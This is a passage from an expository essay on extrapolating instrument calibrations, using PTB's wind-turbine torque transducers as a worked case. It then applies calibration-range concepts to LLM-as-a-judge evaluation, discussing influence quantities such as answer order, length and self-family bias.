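A chemist who calibrated this instrument up to an absorbance of 1 would see an almost perfect straight line. If the chemist extended that line to a solution with a true absorbance of 4, they would underestimate the amount of dye by about a quarter, and the reading would look normal. Knowing the exact amount of stray light would help only partly, because near an absorbance of 4 the reading rises by only 0.09 for each rise of 1 in the true value. An uncertainty of 0.01 in the reading therefore becomes an uncertainty of 0.11 in the calculated absorbance.

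Saturation of this kind had serious consequences in Japan on 11 March 2011. To issue tsunami warnings quickly, the Japan Meteorological Agency estimated an earthquake's magnitude from the size of the recorded shaking. Such estimates level off for the largest earthquakes because they miss the slow movements that carry much of the additional energy. The agency's first estimate was 7.9, but the magnitude was about 9.0, which corresponds to roughly 45 times as much energy. The first warnings therefore forecast a much smaller tsunami than the one that struck. Because 7.9 was a plausible magnitude, the agency could not tell from the number alone that the method had reached its limit.

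Readings inside the calibrated range may not reveal a change outside it. In the stray-light example, the error at an absorbance of 1 is 0.4%, which would easily pass ICH's 15% tolerance for drug assays. But if the chemist calibrated up to an absorbance of 2 with solutions known to within 0.5%, the 2% shortfall at the top would show that the line had begun to bend. How much warning a calibration gives depends on its precision and on how gradually the instrument departs from the fitted relation. Yielding can give much less warning than saturation, because metal may respond almost in proportion to the load until shortly before it bends permanently.

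**The loss of traceability.** The final step establishes only that the laboratory lacks the documented comparisons it would need to claim that an extrapolated result is accurate. The transducer might still measure 1,200 kN in tension very accurately. The lack of comparisons is a good reason for NATA to withhold accreditation, but a weak reason for a customer to assume that the figure is false. UKAS's wording, that traceability may not be assured, is more accurate here than saying that it is lost.

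The gap also matters less if the extrapolated reading has little effect on the final result. UKAS relaxes its traceability requirements for a calibration that a laboratory carries out for its own use, if its contribution changes the expanded uncertainty of the result by no more than 5%. Independent contributions add as squares, so one that is 0.32 times as large as all the others combined raises the total by 5% (√(1 + 0.32²) ≈ 1.05). This suggests that reading a room thermometer 1 °C above its calibrated range may be tolerable if temperature hardly affects the result. But the laboratory must first know that the contribution is small. It may have good grounds for thinking so with the thermometer, but not with the main instrument, because it doesn't know how large that instrument's error is outside the calibrated range.

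### Why interpolation gets different treatment

PTB applied forces of 400 and 480 kN but never 440 kN, so a user who measures 440 kN also relies on a value that PTB did not compare. If missing comparisons are a reason not to extrapolate, they seem to be a reason not to interpolate either.

The difference is that known values on both sides limit how wrong an interpolated result can be. Suppose that a laboratory knows the true relation *f* at two points, *a* and *b*, and draws a straight line between them. If *f* is smooth, the error of the line at a point *x* is

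*f*″(*ξ*) (*x* − *a*)(*x* − *b*) / 2,

where *f*″ is the second derivative, a measure of how sharply the relation curves, and *ξ* is some point in the interval that contains *a*, *b* and *x*. Let *h* be the distance between the two points, and suppose that the second derivative is never larger than *M* in either direction. Between the points, the error is then at most *Mh*²/8. At a distance *d* beyond the upper point, it can reach *Md*(*h* + *d*)/2.

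For two forces 80 kN apart, the largest possible error between them is 800*M*. If a user instead extends a line through PTB's last two points, 800 and 850 kN, to 1,200 kN, then *h* is 50, *d* is 350, and the largest possible error is 70,000*M*. That is about 88 times as large, even if the relation curves no more sharply outside the range than inside it. PTB's fitted curve is more flexible than a straight line, so these figures illustrate how the possible error grows outside the range and are not an estimate of the transducer's error.

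To limit the error between two calibration points with this formula, a laboratory needs a value of *M* only for the interval between them, and neighbouring points give it some idea of how much the relation curves there. To limit the error at 1,200 kN, it needs a value of *M* that holds all the way from 800 to 1,200 kN. Most of that interval has no calibration points, so the laboratory would have to assume how the relation behaves there, which is what it is trying to show. Statistical formulas for the uncertainty of a fitted line give larger uncertainties outside the range, but they also depend on the assumption that the line continues.

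Interpolation has two further advantages. If the signal always rises with the load, a signal between those for 400 and 480 kN must come from a load between 400 and 480 kN, even if the relation is not smooth. A signal higher than the one for 850 kN shows only that the load is above 850 kN, not how far above. A laboratory can also test its interpolation with existing data, by leaving out the reading at 400 kN, predicting it from the others and checking the prediction. Leaving out the reading at 850 kN tests extrapolation from 800 to 850 kN, but not from 850 to 1,200 kN.

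Interpolation is not always safe. If an instrument switches to a different circuit halfway up its range, its readings may jump between two calibration points, and a line drawn between those points will miss the jump. This is why ILAC and NATA attach conditions to interpolation.

The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is less clear when there are several influence quantities. Suppose the cook checks the kitchen scale from 0 to 2,000 g at 20 °C, but only with a 100 g weight at 35 °C. A 1,900 g bag at 35 °C is within the tested ranges of both load and temperature, but the cook has made no comparison near that combination. A certificate that listed separate intervals for load and temperature would not show this gap.

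### When a physical law permits extrapolation

Some instruments follow laws that scientists have tested far beyond the range of any single calibration. If absorbance is proportional to concentration, a chemist might reasonably ask why a calibration at low concentrations can't also be used at high ones.

Laboratory rules restrict extrapolation partly because an instrument can depart from a law that the sample still follows. In the stray-light example, the Beer–Lambert law held for the dye at every value in the table, but the readings departed from it because the detector also received light that had not passed through the solution. Extrapolation is justified only if both the sample and the instrument follow the law at the new value. The chemist can test for stray light separately, for example with a filter that should block all light at that wavelength. If the detector still registers light,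 the chemist can estimate where the readings will start to level off.

An independent check of this kind provides evidence that a general law holds for a particular instrument. It would count towards a Type B evaluation under EA's rules, but NATA's criteria contain no exception for well-understood instruments. A ban without exceptions will sometimes exclude good results, but it means assessors don't have to decide whether each laboratory understands its instrument well enough. That trade-off may be reasonable where a new calibration is inexpensive, but hard to justify where no reference exists at the value the customer needs.

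ICH makes an exception for sample storage. If a laboratory has shown that a chemical drug remains stable in blood at −20 °C, it may assume without testing that the drug is also stable at −70 or −80 °C. ICH doesn't give a reason, but a likely one is that the reactions that break down small molecules generally slow down as the temperature falls. Knowing the direction of this change is enough to conclude that colder storage is at least as safe, but the laboratory would need to know much more to predict how long the drug would last at +20 °C.

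For biological drugs, such as antibodies, ICH allows only interpolation. A laboratory that has shown stability at both −20 °C and −70 °C does not have to test the temperatures in between, but it cannot infer stability at −70 °C from results at −20 °C alone. Proteins can lose their shape or clump together as they freeze, so colder storage is not always safer.

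## How uncertainty beyond the calibrated range is estimated

When no reference exists at the value a customer needs, a laboratory can still extrapolate and estimate the uncertainty of the result. A standard formula gives the part of that uncertainty that comes from scatter in the calibration readings. The rest depends on how the instrument behaves outside the calibrated range, which the laboratory has to judge from other evidence.

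### The uncertainty of a fitted line

Suppose that a laboratory takes *n* readings at known values and fits a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the readings. The standard uncertainty of the line's height at a value *x* is

*u*(*x*) = *s* · √(1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*ₓₓ).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the readings about the line, *x̄* is the mean of the calibration values, and *S*ₓₓ is the sum of their squared distances from *x̄*. The term 1/*n* accounts for the possibility that the whole line is too high or too low. The line may also have the wrong slope, which has no effect at *x̄*, because a least-squares line always passes through the mean reading there, but has a growing effect with distance from *x̄*.

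Take five readings at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with *s* = 0.1. Then *x̄* is 3 and *S*ₓₓ is 10, and the formula gives these values:

| *x* | Standard uncertainty of the line |
|---|---|
| 3 (middle of the range) | 0.045 |
| 5 (top of the range) | 0.077 |
| 7 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.226 |
| 20 | 0.539 |

At *x* = 10, the uncertainty is about three times as large as at the top of the range. If the laboratory knows *s* from long experience, it can multiply the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor of about 2 and report ±0.45. If it has to estimate *s* from these five readings alone, the coverage factor is 3.18 and the interval widens to ±0.72.

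The formula assumes that the errors in the readings are independent and equally large on average. It also assumes that the true relation is a straight line up to *x* = 10, which no reading between 1 and 5 can establish.

### When the straight line is the wrong model

Suppose the true relation contains a small curved term, 0.01*x*², which the laboratory doesn't know about. Inside the range, the fitted line accounts for most of this term by tilting slightly. The table shows how much of the term the line misses, leaving out random scatter.

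| *x* | Curved term | Part absorbed by the line | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Inside the range, the line is off by at most 0.02, a fifth of the scatter of a single reading, so the laboratory would see nothing unusual. At *x* = 10 the error is 0.47, slightly more than the ±0.45 from the formula but within the wider interval of ±0.72.

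Taking more readings makes the mismatch between the uncertainty and the error worse. With ten readings at each of the five values, the standard uncertainty at *x* = 10 falls from 0.226 to 0.071, but the error stays at 0.47, which is more than six times the new standard uncertainty. Each average of ten readings still scatters by about 0.03, so errors of 0.02 inside the range remain hard to detect. The curve would start to become noticeable only with about a hundred readings at each value.

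The choice of calibration values can mislead in a similar way. If the laboratory takes two readings at *x* = 1 and three at *x* = 5, the formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.157 at *x* = 10. But a straight line can always pass through two averages, so these readings cannot show whether the true relationship is curved.

The laboratory could instead allow for curvature by fitting a parabola. With the original five readings, this raises the standard uncertainty from 0.077 to 0.094 at *x* = 5, but from 0.226 to 1.28 at *x* = 10. Most of the extrapolated line's apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that the relation is straight. An error bar on an AI judge's corrected score has the same weakness if it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

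### A torque transducer too large for its calibration machine

PTB met this problem when it began to measure the efficiency of large wind turbines, which is the electrical power a turbine delivers divided by the mechanical power that turns it. The mechanical power depends on the shaft's speed and torque. A weight of about 100 tonnes at the end of a one-metre arm produces a torque of 1 MN·m. According to Geva, a turbine turning at ten revolutions per minute needs about 1 MN·m for every megawatt, so current turbines need roughly 5 to 10 MN·m. Until 2023, the world's largest torque calibration machine, at PTB, reached 1.1 MN·m.

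PTB acquired a transducer for torques up to 5 MN·m to calibrate turbine test benches. The transducer is a steel shaft fitted with strain gauges, thin metal grids whose electrical resistance changes as the shaft twists. PTB's guide for test bench operators, *Traceable Torque Measurement under Rotation in Nacelle Test Benches* (Weidinger and Foyer, 2019), requires such a transducer to cover the bench's operating range and to be calibrated over that whole range. According to the guide, calibration above 1.1 MN·m was impossible, so PTB had developed an extrapolation method.

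Some work did not need extrapolation. In *Calibration of torque measurement under constant rotation in a wind turbine*, Weidinger, Foyer and colleagues (2019) used the transducer on a test bench in Aachen only up to 1.1 MN·m, although the turbine on the bench could withstand 1.6 MN·m. They stated that efficiency measurements need an accuracy better than 0.2%.

For higher torques, PTB and its partners in the European project WindEFCY had to extrapolate. *Report describing the calibration of the 5 MN m torque transfer standard* (Weidinger, Song and colleagues, 2023) sets out three methods. The project aimed for an uncertainty below 0.1% up to 1.1 MN·m and below 0.5% up to 5 MN·m. The first target was achievable because the transducer's expanded uncertainty at 1.1 MN·m was about 0.08%, nearly all of it from the calibration machine. Meeting the second target depended on the extrapolation method.

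### Regression

One method estimates uncertainty using the formula for a fitted line, weighted towards the more certain readings. Applied to eight clockwise torques from 100 kN·m to 1.1 MN·m, it gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.049% at 1.1 MN·m, 0.057% at 4 MN·m and 0.061% at 100 MN·m, twenty times the transducer's capacity.

The percentage uncertainty hardly rises because only the slope matters far from the calibration points. If the slope is uncertain by 0.06%, the predicted signal is uncertain by about 0.06% at any large torque. The absolute uncertainty keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the signal.

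At 100 MN·m, however, the transducer would no longer work. Weidinger and colleagues calculate a shear stress in the shaft of about 22 MPa at 1.1 MN·m. Stress rises in proportion to torque, so it would be about 100 MPa at 5 MN·m, which ordinary structural steel can bear, and about 2,000 MPa at 100 MN·m, which is too much even for very strong steel. An engineer therefore has good reason to expect a nearly straight line up to 5 MN·m, but not up to 100 MN·m. The regression formula does not account for the strength of steel and gives almost the same percentage at both torques.

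The estimated uncertainty is also too low inside the calibrated range. At 1.1 MN·m, the regression gives 0.049%, although the torque the calibration machine applied was uncertain by 0.08%. The calculation treats the errors at the eight torques as independent, so they partly cancel. But some of the machine's errors affect every torque in the same way. For example, if its lever arm is 0.05% longer than PTB believes, every torque is wrong by 0.05%, and averaging more points does not reduce that error.

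The team repeated the analysis by simulating ten million sets of readings. This gave uncertainties about 20% lower, which matches the drop in coverage factor from 2.45 to 1.96. The simulation and the formula assume the same straight line, so their agreement is no evidence that the line continues beyond the calibrated range. The team also tried cubic splines, which are flexible curves joined end to end. These gave much larger uncertainties, and the team notes that splines are generally unsuitable for extrapolation.

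### The worst case for an accuracy class

Another method starts from the transducer's accuracy class. DIN 51309, the German standard for calibrating torque instruments, has classes from 0.05 (the best) to 5. Each class limits several kinds of error. In class 0.5, readings may differ by up to 0.25% when the laboratory repeats a series and by up to 0.5% when it also turns the transducer. The method assumes that every error is as large as the class permits and converts each limit to a standard deviation. It then adds the squares of these deviations, takes the square root and doubles it. For class 0.5, this gives an uncertainty of 0.36%.

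Using this figure at 5 MN·m means assuming that the transducer would still meet the limits of class 0.5 there. The estimate is the same just above 1.1 MN·m as at 5 MN·m. Weidinger and colleagues object that it leaves out the uncertainty of the extrapolation itself.

Another difficulty is that the estimate depends on the calibration machine. Most of the transducer's own errors were small enough for class 0.05, but it was in class 0.5 because the machine's uncertainty of 0.08% exceeded the 0.04% that class 0.2 allows. With a better machine, the transducer might have reached class 0.2, for which the worst case is 0.144%. The estimate at 5 MN·m would then have fallen by more than half, although nobody would have learned anything new about the transducer at that torque.

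### Scaling by the torque ratio

Weidinger's method extends the fitted line and multiplies the relative uncertainty at the top of the calibrated range by a factor. In the simplest version, the factor is the ratio of the target torque to the highest calibrated torque. For 5 MN·m, it is 5/1.1, or about 4.5, so the relative uncertainty rises from about 0.083% to 0.38%, and the absolute uncertainty from about 0.9 kN·m to 19 kN·m.

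Two versions are more cautious and add to the ratio. One adds the worst-case uncertainty of the class, 0.36, which raises the factor to 4.9 and the result to 0.40%. The other adds the class limits for each kind of error and for the calibration machine, about 1.9 in all, which raises the factor to 6.4 and the result to 0.53%. Whether the project met its target of 0.5% therefore depends on the version used. Weidinger and colleagues advise choosing according to the purpose of the measurement, the importance of the results and additional influences such as rotation.

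These additions are a safety margin rather than a derived quantity. They add percentages to a ratio, so their size depends on how the percentages are written. If 0.36% were written as 0.0036, the factor would rise only from 4.545 to 4.549.

The simple ratio is easier to interpret. It grows in proportion to the torque, as the relative error does if the true relation departs from a straight line through zero by a term in the square of the torque. If the departure is a cubed term, the relative error grows with the square of the torque, increasing about 21 times between 1.1 and 5 MN·m. The cubic case may be more relevant here, because a squared term would make the transducer respond differently to clockwise and anticlockwise torque, and the two measured slopes differ by only about 0.01%. A cubic departure of 0.02% at 1.1 MN·m would reach about 0.4% at 5 MN·m, slightly more than the simple ratio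 allows.

Scaling also has a weakness of the regression formula, because it multiplies whatever uncertainty was found inside the range. In the example with the curved term, if the signal were proportional to *x*, the rule would double the relative uncertainty between *x* = 5 and *x* = 10, and so quadruple the absolute uncertainty. With five readings, this gives a standard uncertainty of 0.31, which is doubled to give an expanded uncertainty of 0.62, enough to cover the error of 0.47. With fifty readings, the expanded uncertainty is only about 0.20, too small to cover the error.

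The table compares the methods' expanded uncertainties for the transducer under clockwise torque. The regression value at 5 MN·m is interpolated between the team's values at 4 and 8 MN·m.

| Method | 2 MN·m | 4 MN·m | 5 MN·m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.054% | 0.057% | 0.058% |
| Worst case for the class | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Torque ratio | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.38% |
| Torque ratio plus class uncertainty | 0.18% | 0.33% | 0.40% |
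| Torque ratio plus class limits | 0.30% | 0.45% | 0.53% |

At 5 MN·m, the largest uncertainty estimate is about nine times the smallest, although all the estimates start from the same transducer and calibration machine. They differ because each method makes different assumptions about torques beyond the calibrated range. A user who needs an uncertainty of 0.2% could measure up to about 2.5 MN·m using the simple ratio, but could make no measurements using the worst case for the class.

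### Evidence that the line continues

To test whether the line can be extended, the WindEFCY team used a smaller transducer with a capacity of 20 kN·m, which PTB can calibrate over its full range. They measured it up to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of capacity and compared the slopes. The slopes differed by about three parts in a million, a tenth of the calibration uncertainty. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that a line obtained from part of the range can legitimately be used over the whole range.

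The test was close to the actual problem in how far it extrapolated. Going from 20% to 100% of capacity is a factor of 5, compared with 4.5 for the large transducer. Based on the team's figures, the simple ratio would have given an uncertainty of 0.015% for this step. That is about fifty times the difference found, so the rule was very cautious for the small transducer.

But the test compared slopes, and one comparison cannot show how often an interval of 0.38% would contain the true value. It also used a single transducer with 1/250 of the larger device's capacity. Whether the result applies to the larger device depends on how similar the two are in design, material and mounting, which is again a matter of engineering judgement.

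For the large transducer, the team could compare only calibrations within the available range, with maximum torques of about 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1 MN·m. They report that the slopes differ by about 8 × 10⁻⁸ but give no unit. If the unit is that of the slope, mV/V per kN·m, the difference is about 0.03%, well below the calibration's uncertainty of 0.08%. In that case, extrapolating from 0.4 to 1.1 MN·m would have worked, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about the next 3.9 MN·m.

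According to the literature, the difference between readings under rising and falling torque should grow with the highest torque applied. In the partial calibrations under clockwise torque, however, it stayed at about 0.002% whether the maximum was 0.6, 0.8 or 1.1 MN·m. A small, constant difference is welcome, but the expected pattern is harder to rely on outside the calibrated range when it did not hold inside.

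Some indirect evidence also comes from higher torques. Between the calibrations of 2020 and 2022, engineers at a test bench in Bremerhaven loaded the transducer to 5 MN·m for the first time. If the shaft had deformed permanently, its signal without load should have shifted. The team describes the change in this signal from 2020 to 2023 as linear over time for one of the two measuring circuits and more random for the other. The slopes of both circuits drifted almost linearly. With only three calibrations, a small jump could look like steady drift, but major damage seems unlikely. This supports the view that the steel remained elastic at 5 MN·m, but it doesn't show that the signal there was within 0.38% of the line.

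Theory is not accurate enough to resolve this either. Treating the shaft as a simple hollow cylinder, the team calculated a signal of 0.2885 mV/V at 1.1 MN·m, where the calibration gave 0.2857 mV/V. The 1% difference is reasonable for a simplified calculation but several times larger than the uncertainties at issue. The extrapolation therefore uses the slope from the calibration and relies on theory only for the claim that the line is straight.

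Weidinger and colleagues say that the scaling method does not replace calibration and that a laboratory should use it only where calibration is impossible. They call the resulting measurements "partially traceable". The chain of calibrations behind this transducer ends at 1.1 MN·m.

### Rotation as a second extrapolation

Rotation, like the torque, was outside the conditions covered by the certificate. PTB calibrates a transducer while it stands still, but on a test bench the transducer turns up to about 20 times a minute. No laboratory could calibrate torque under rotation, so the team had to estimate the effect of rotation.

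They first calculated that, at 25 revolutions per minute, centrifugal force widens the shaft by about a hundredth of a micrometre, which changes the signal by about one part in ten million. The effect should be even smaller in practice, because the widening stretches all four strain gauges alike and their circuit cancels changes common to all of them. The team cautioned that imbalance, asymmetry or friction might still have a measurable influence.

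On the test bench in Aachen, the overall uncertainty of torque measurements under rotation was between 0.29% and 0.65%, about four to eight times the 0.08% from the static calibration. These figures include dynamic effects. The generator makes the torque ripple during each revolution, and the bench's control system adds further changes, especially at low torque. The calculation for the shaft may well have been correct, but it covered only one effect of rotation, and others mattered more.

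The transducer's users could measure the effect of temperature instead of relying on theory. In their 2019 work, Weidinger and colleagues wrapped the transducer in a heating blanket inside the calibration machine and raised the temperature inside it from about 21 to 33 °C. The test bench was about 5 °C warmer than the laboratory, so they could interpolate between the calibrations at the two temperatures, which gave a change in sensitivity of about 0.015%.

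### A machine that reaches 5 MN·m

PTB's new torque machine, which first applied 5 MN·m in 2023, removes the need for most of this extrapolation. Geva gives the limits of extrapolation as a reason for building the machine, since an extrapolated result cannot replace a traceable one.

The machine determines a large torque from force and distance, which PTB can already measure well. The transducer under test twists the lever, two force transducers hold the lever's ends, and force times distance gives the torque. At full torque, forces of 1,168 kN and 828 kN each act about 2.5 m from the centre, giving about 4,990 kN·m. Other parts of the lever's suspension carry roughly 0.05% of the torque, and Geva corrects for this.

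The expanded uncertainty of this torque is 0.032%, and Geva states a maximum of 0.15% for the range from 2.5 to 5 MN·m. Even 0.15% is less than half the uncertainty that the scaling method gives at 5 MN·m. However, these figures apply to the torque that the machine produces, so a transducer calibrated on the machine would have a somewhat larger uncertainty because of its own errors.

Such a machine solves the problem only if its own parts stay within their calibrated ranges. At these forces, both force transducers stay within range, with margins of about 3%. The amplifier correction is more limiting because it extends only to about 890 kN.

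When the torque is reversed, the transducers swap roles, and at full torque the second must bear 1,168 kN of compression. PTB calibrated it in compression twice in July 2022, first up to 1,200 kN and then, nine days later on a smaller machine, up to 1,000 kN. Geva's stated practice is to use the most recent calibration in each direction. If that also holds here, the 1,168 kN load is about 17% above the range of the equation that converts the signal to force, even though the earlier calibration would have covered it.

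At low torque, the force on one transducer falls below its calibrated range. At about 1 MN·m, the weight of the lever nearly cancels the pull of the torque on one side, so the transducer there carries only 27 kN in tension, below the 80 kN at which its calibration begins. Geva marks such forces as extrapolated. The uncertainty assigned to this force contributes less than 1% of the variance of the torque, but that share depends on an extrapolated figure. An error of 1 kN in the force would change the torque by 2.5 kN·m, more than the 2.1 kN·m that Geva states for the expanded uncertainty of the whole torque. A 1 kN error is plausible, since the other force transducer's two zero readings differed by more than that.

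This matters because Geva plans to validate the new machine by comparing it with the old one, which only goes up to 1.1 MN·m. Because the lever's weight adds a constant compression of about 170 kN, both force transducers are within their calibrated ranges only from about 1.25 MN·m upwards, apart from very low torques for which Geva states no uncertainty. The two machines could be compared from 0.5 to 1.1 MN·m, but the new machine relies on an extrapolated force throughout that range. Geva puts the new machine's uncertainty near 1 MN·m at 0.21%, so agreement there would not be precise enough to test the 0.032% claimed at 5 MN·m. That claim is based mainly on the calibrations of the force transducers and the measured length of the lever.

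The new machine could also be used to check the extrapolated line directly. Geva used the 5 MN·m transducer in it, but the dissertation characterises the machine and leaves the study of torque measurements during a calibration to later work. The line from the calibration up to 1.1 MN·m predicts a signal of about 1.299 mV/V at 5 MN·m. The simple scaling method gives an uncertainty range of 1.294 to 1.304 mV/V around this prediction, and the regression gives 1.298 to 1.300 mV/V. Because the torque itself is known to 0.032%, a reading of 1.302 mV/V would be compatible with the scaling method but would show that the regression's uncertainty is too small.

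## What the calibrated range of an AI judge would be

The range of PTB's force transducer in tension is 80 to 850 kN. Two numbers are enough because force lies on a single scale and the certificate lists everything else as a condition. An AI judge has no such obvious scale. Evaluators must first decide what counts as the instrument, and then which features of an output define the range and which are conditions.

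### The judge as a whole configuration

If a validation applies only to the complete judge, as Wang and colleagues hold, changing any part calls for a new check. In one test by Usami and colleagues, the software that reads the verdicts accepted only one exact format. It rejected 188 of a model's 306 responses under a neutral instruction, because the model had wrapped its verdicts in formatting marks, but only 23 under a stricter instruction about when to declare a tie. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore counts the handling of unreadable verdicts as part of a judge's reliability.

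People often correct typing errors in prompts, so treating every edit as creating a new judge would be impractical. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish small disturbances that a good judge should tolerate, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, from changes to the prompt's structure. A restructured prompt, for example one with the rubric items in a new order, is in effect a new measurement instrument and needs its own check. This distinction is reasonable, but evaluators still have to test whether a particular judge tolerates the small edits.

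Users may also not know which configuration of a judge they have, whereas they can identify a force transducer by its serial number. Usami and colleagues used a model hosted by an outside service and could confirm the name the service reported, but not that the model behind it had stayed the same. Wang and colleagues keep their judge's prompt, model version and decoding settings confidential. Meta's engineers can tell when one of these changes, but outsiders cannot tell whether the published precision of 94.4% still applies to the judge in use.

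### What the range is a range of

The nearest equivalent of force is the quality of the output. For a judge that passes or fails answers, quality has only two values, correct and incorrect, and a calibration set with enough answers of each kind covers both. If sensitivity and specificity stay constant, the correction then works for a model of any accuracy, because the share of answers the judge passes rises linearly with the share that are correct.

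The range of answer quality matters more when the judge gives scores. If a calibration set contains hardly any bad answers, nobody has checked how the judge scores them. Choi and colleagues point out that a judge offered scores from 1 to 5 may in practice use only 3, 4 and 5. Its nominal interval is then wider than the interval of scores it actually gives.

Task difficulty is another candidate. Evaluators can measure it, for example by the share of models that solve a problem, but this measures how hard the problem is to solve. A hard problem with a short numerical answer may be easy to grade against an answer key, while an essay on an easy topic may be hard to grade. The range should be stated in terms of how hard responses are to grade, and solving difficulty is an imperfect substitute for that.

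A judge's performance depends on the subject domain. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that a judge's rank could shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks. An average over domains can hide a failure. One of Usami and colleagues' judges passed the overall test on 485 items, but under strict tie instructions it agreed with the benchmark's preferred answer on only 37.7% of the items about following precise instructions.

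Domains and languages have no natural order, so a range statement has to list each one it covers. A laboratory that calibrates a thermometer at 10 and 30 °C may be able to interpolate to 20 °C, but no domain lies between retail and telecommunications in the same sense.

The last candidate is the capability of the model that wrote the output. Han and colleagues' calibration set shows how capability differs from quality. Four models wrote the answers, each under three conditions: without any source text, with text retrieved by a search, and with the right text. This is a sensible way to get both good and bad answers, but the bad ones are mostly what these four models write when they lack information, and a stronger model may make different mistakes. The set therefore probably covers a wide range of quality but a narrow range of capability.

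### Whether capability is an influence quantity

Suppose a weak and a strong model both fail to solve the same mathematics problem. The weak model's solution has an arithmetic slip in the second line, and the strong model's is a tidy proof that relies on a false intermediate claim. A judge meant to measure correctness should give both the same verdict, since both are wrong. If it rejects the first and passes the second, the difference cannot come from the measurand. Something that goes with the model's capability has changed the relation between indication and result, which makes capability an influence quantity.

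Capability should be treated as an influence quantity when a judge grades individual outputs, even though many evaluators use judges to find out which model is more capable. The measurand for a single output is its correctness, while the measurand for a model is the share of its outputs that are correct, which usually rises with capability. A stronger model can have a higher pass rate because more of its answers are right or because the judge misses more of its errors. The evaluator wants to measure only the first effect, and can't separate it from the second without treating capability this way.

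A better objection is that the tidy proof might deserve a higher score than the one with the slip. If the rubric gives partial credit, the two solutions may differ in quality, and part of the difference in scores would then come from a difference in the measurand. So whether capability is an influence quantity depends on how the evaluator defines quality, which the rubric should specify before anyone measures the effect. Usami and colleagues make the same point about style, which they treat as a nuisance only because their task defines quality as a checklist of required content.

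A judge sees only the text, so the author's capability can affect the verdict only through features of the text, such as how well hidden the errors are. If evaluators could list and measure all these features, they would not need to record the author. Until then, they can use the author's capability as a proxy for these features, much as a weighing machine's location serves as a proxy for everything that changes when the machine moves.

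To measure the effect, an evaluator has to hold quality constant while changing the author, much as Weidinger's team heated a torque transducer to see how its sensitivity changed. With a pass-or-fail judge, the evaluator can calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each author. The authors should answer the same problems, and the evaluator should compare errors on problems of similar difficulty. Otherwise the strong model's errors will come mainly from hard problems, because it solves the easy ones, and the effect of difficulty will look like an effect of capability. Difficulty may explain some of the drop that Singh, Xu and colleagues found in their trained judges' performance on stronger models' mathematics solutions.

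### Order, length and the judge's own family

Answer order is a clear example of an influence quantity because it changes nothing about the answers. Evaluators measure its effect by showing a judge the same pair twice with the order swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when ties were not allowed, swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across four families of open models. A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict half the time, so a rate above 50% means that many verdicts follow the position rather than the content.

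These figures don't hold for all judges. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), position bias has almost disappeared from judges released in 2026. But *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports that its judges gave the first answer about half a point more on a ten-point scale. A range statement therefore needs a figure for the particular judge.

Averaging over both orders removes a pure position effect. PTB did the same with its force transducer, turning it to several positions and averaging the readings. But as Awuni and colleagues describe, when the two orders give different winners, the pair becomes a tie, and any real preference the judge had between the answers is lost.

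The effect of length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may also be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, some of which may have been deserved. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a more controlled test, which added an authoritative-sounding clause with no new content. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, preferred the longer version in every pair, as well as every answer with added formatting. However, it penalised obvious padding, and the strongest judges tested were close to neutral. Word count alone therefore describes this influence quantity poorly.

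Recent studies disagree about how much verbosity bias still matters. Norman, Rivera and Hughes put it below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, whereas *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* classes verbosity as a bias in all five of its 2026 language-model judges. The studies use different tests, so their results are not directly comparable. The bias can also vary by language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, when judges named a winner where people saw a tie, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The figure was 53.6% in Yoruba and 79.4% in Spanish, so a length correction fitted in one language may be wrong in another.

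Judges also favour text from their own model or its relatives. To separate this bias from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each answer got from its own model with its average rank from the other seven judges. On average, a judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 places higher than the others did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins would have made Claude Opus 5 look more biased, because it ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors. But the other judges also ranked its answers best, and its bias was 0.97 places, below the average. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, which suggests that they respond to features of the text. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the 1.22 places measure disagreement with the other judges, not error.

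Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family, with no judge grading its own answers. When they compared how different judges treated the same family, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 percentage points, and the average over four families was 6.7 points. An earlier measure in the study compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. By that measure, Qwen appeared to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but the measure mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, with a correlation of 0.95. A calibration set with no outputs from the judge's own family cannot reveal this bias, so the stated conditions should include how the judge is related to the model that wrote the answers.

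### Item response theory

Examiners use *item response theory* to work out, from a set of answers, both how able the students are and how the questions behave. Choi and colleagues apply it to judges. In their version, the graded response model, every output has a hidden quality *θ*, and the probability that the judge gives it a score of at least *k* is

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ))).

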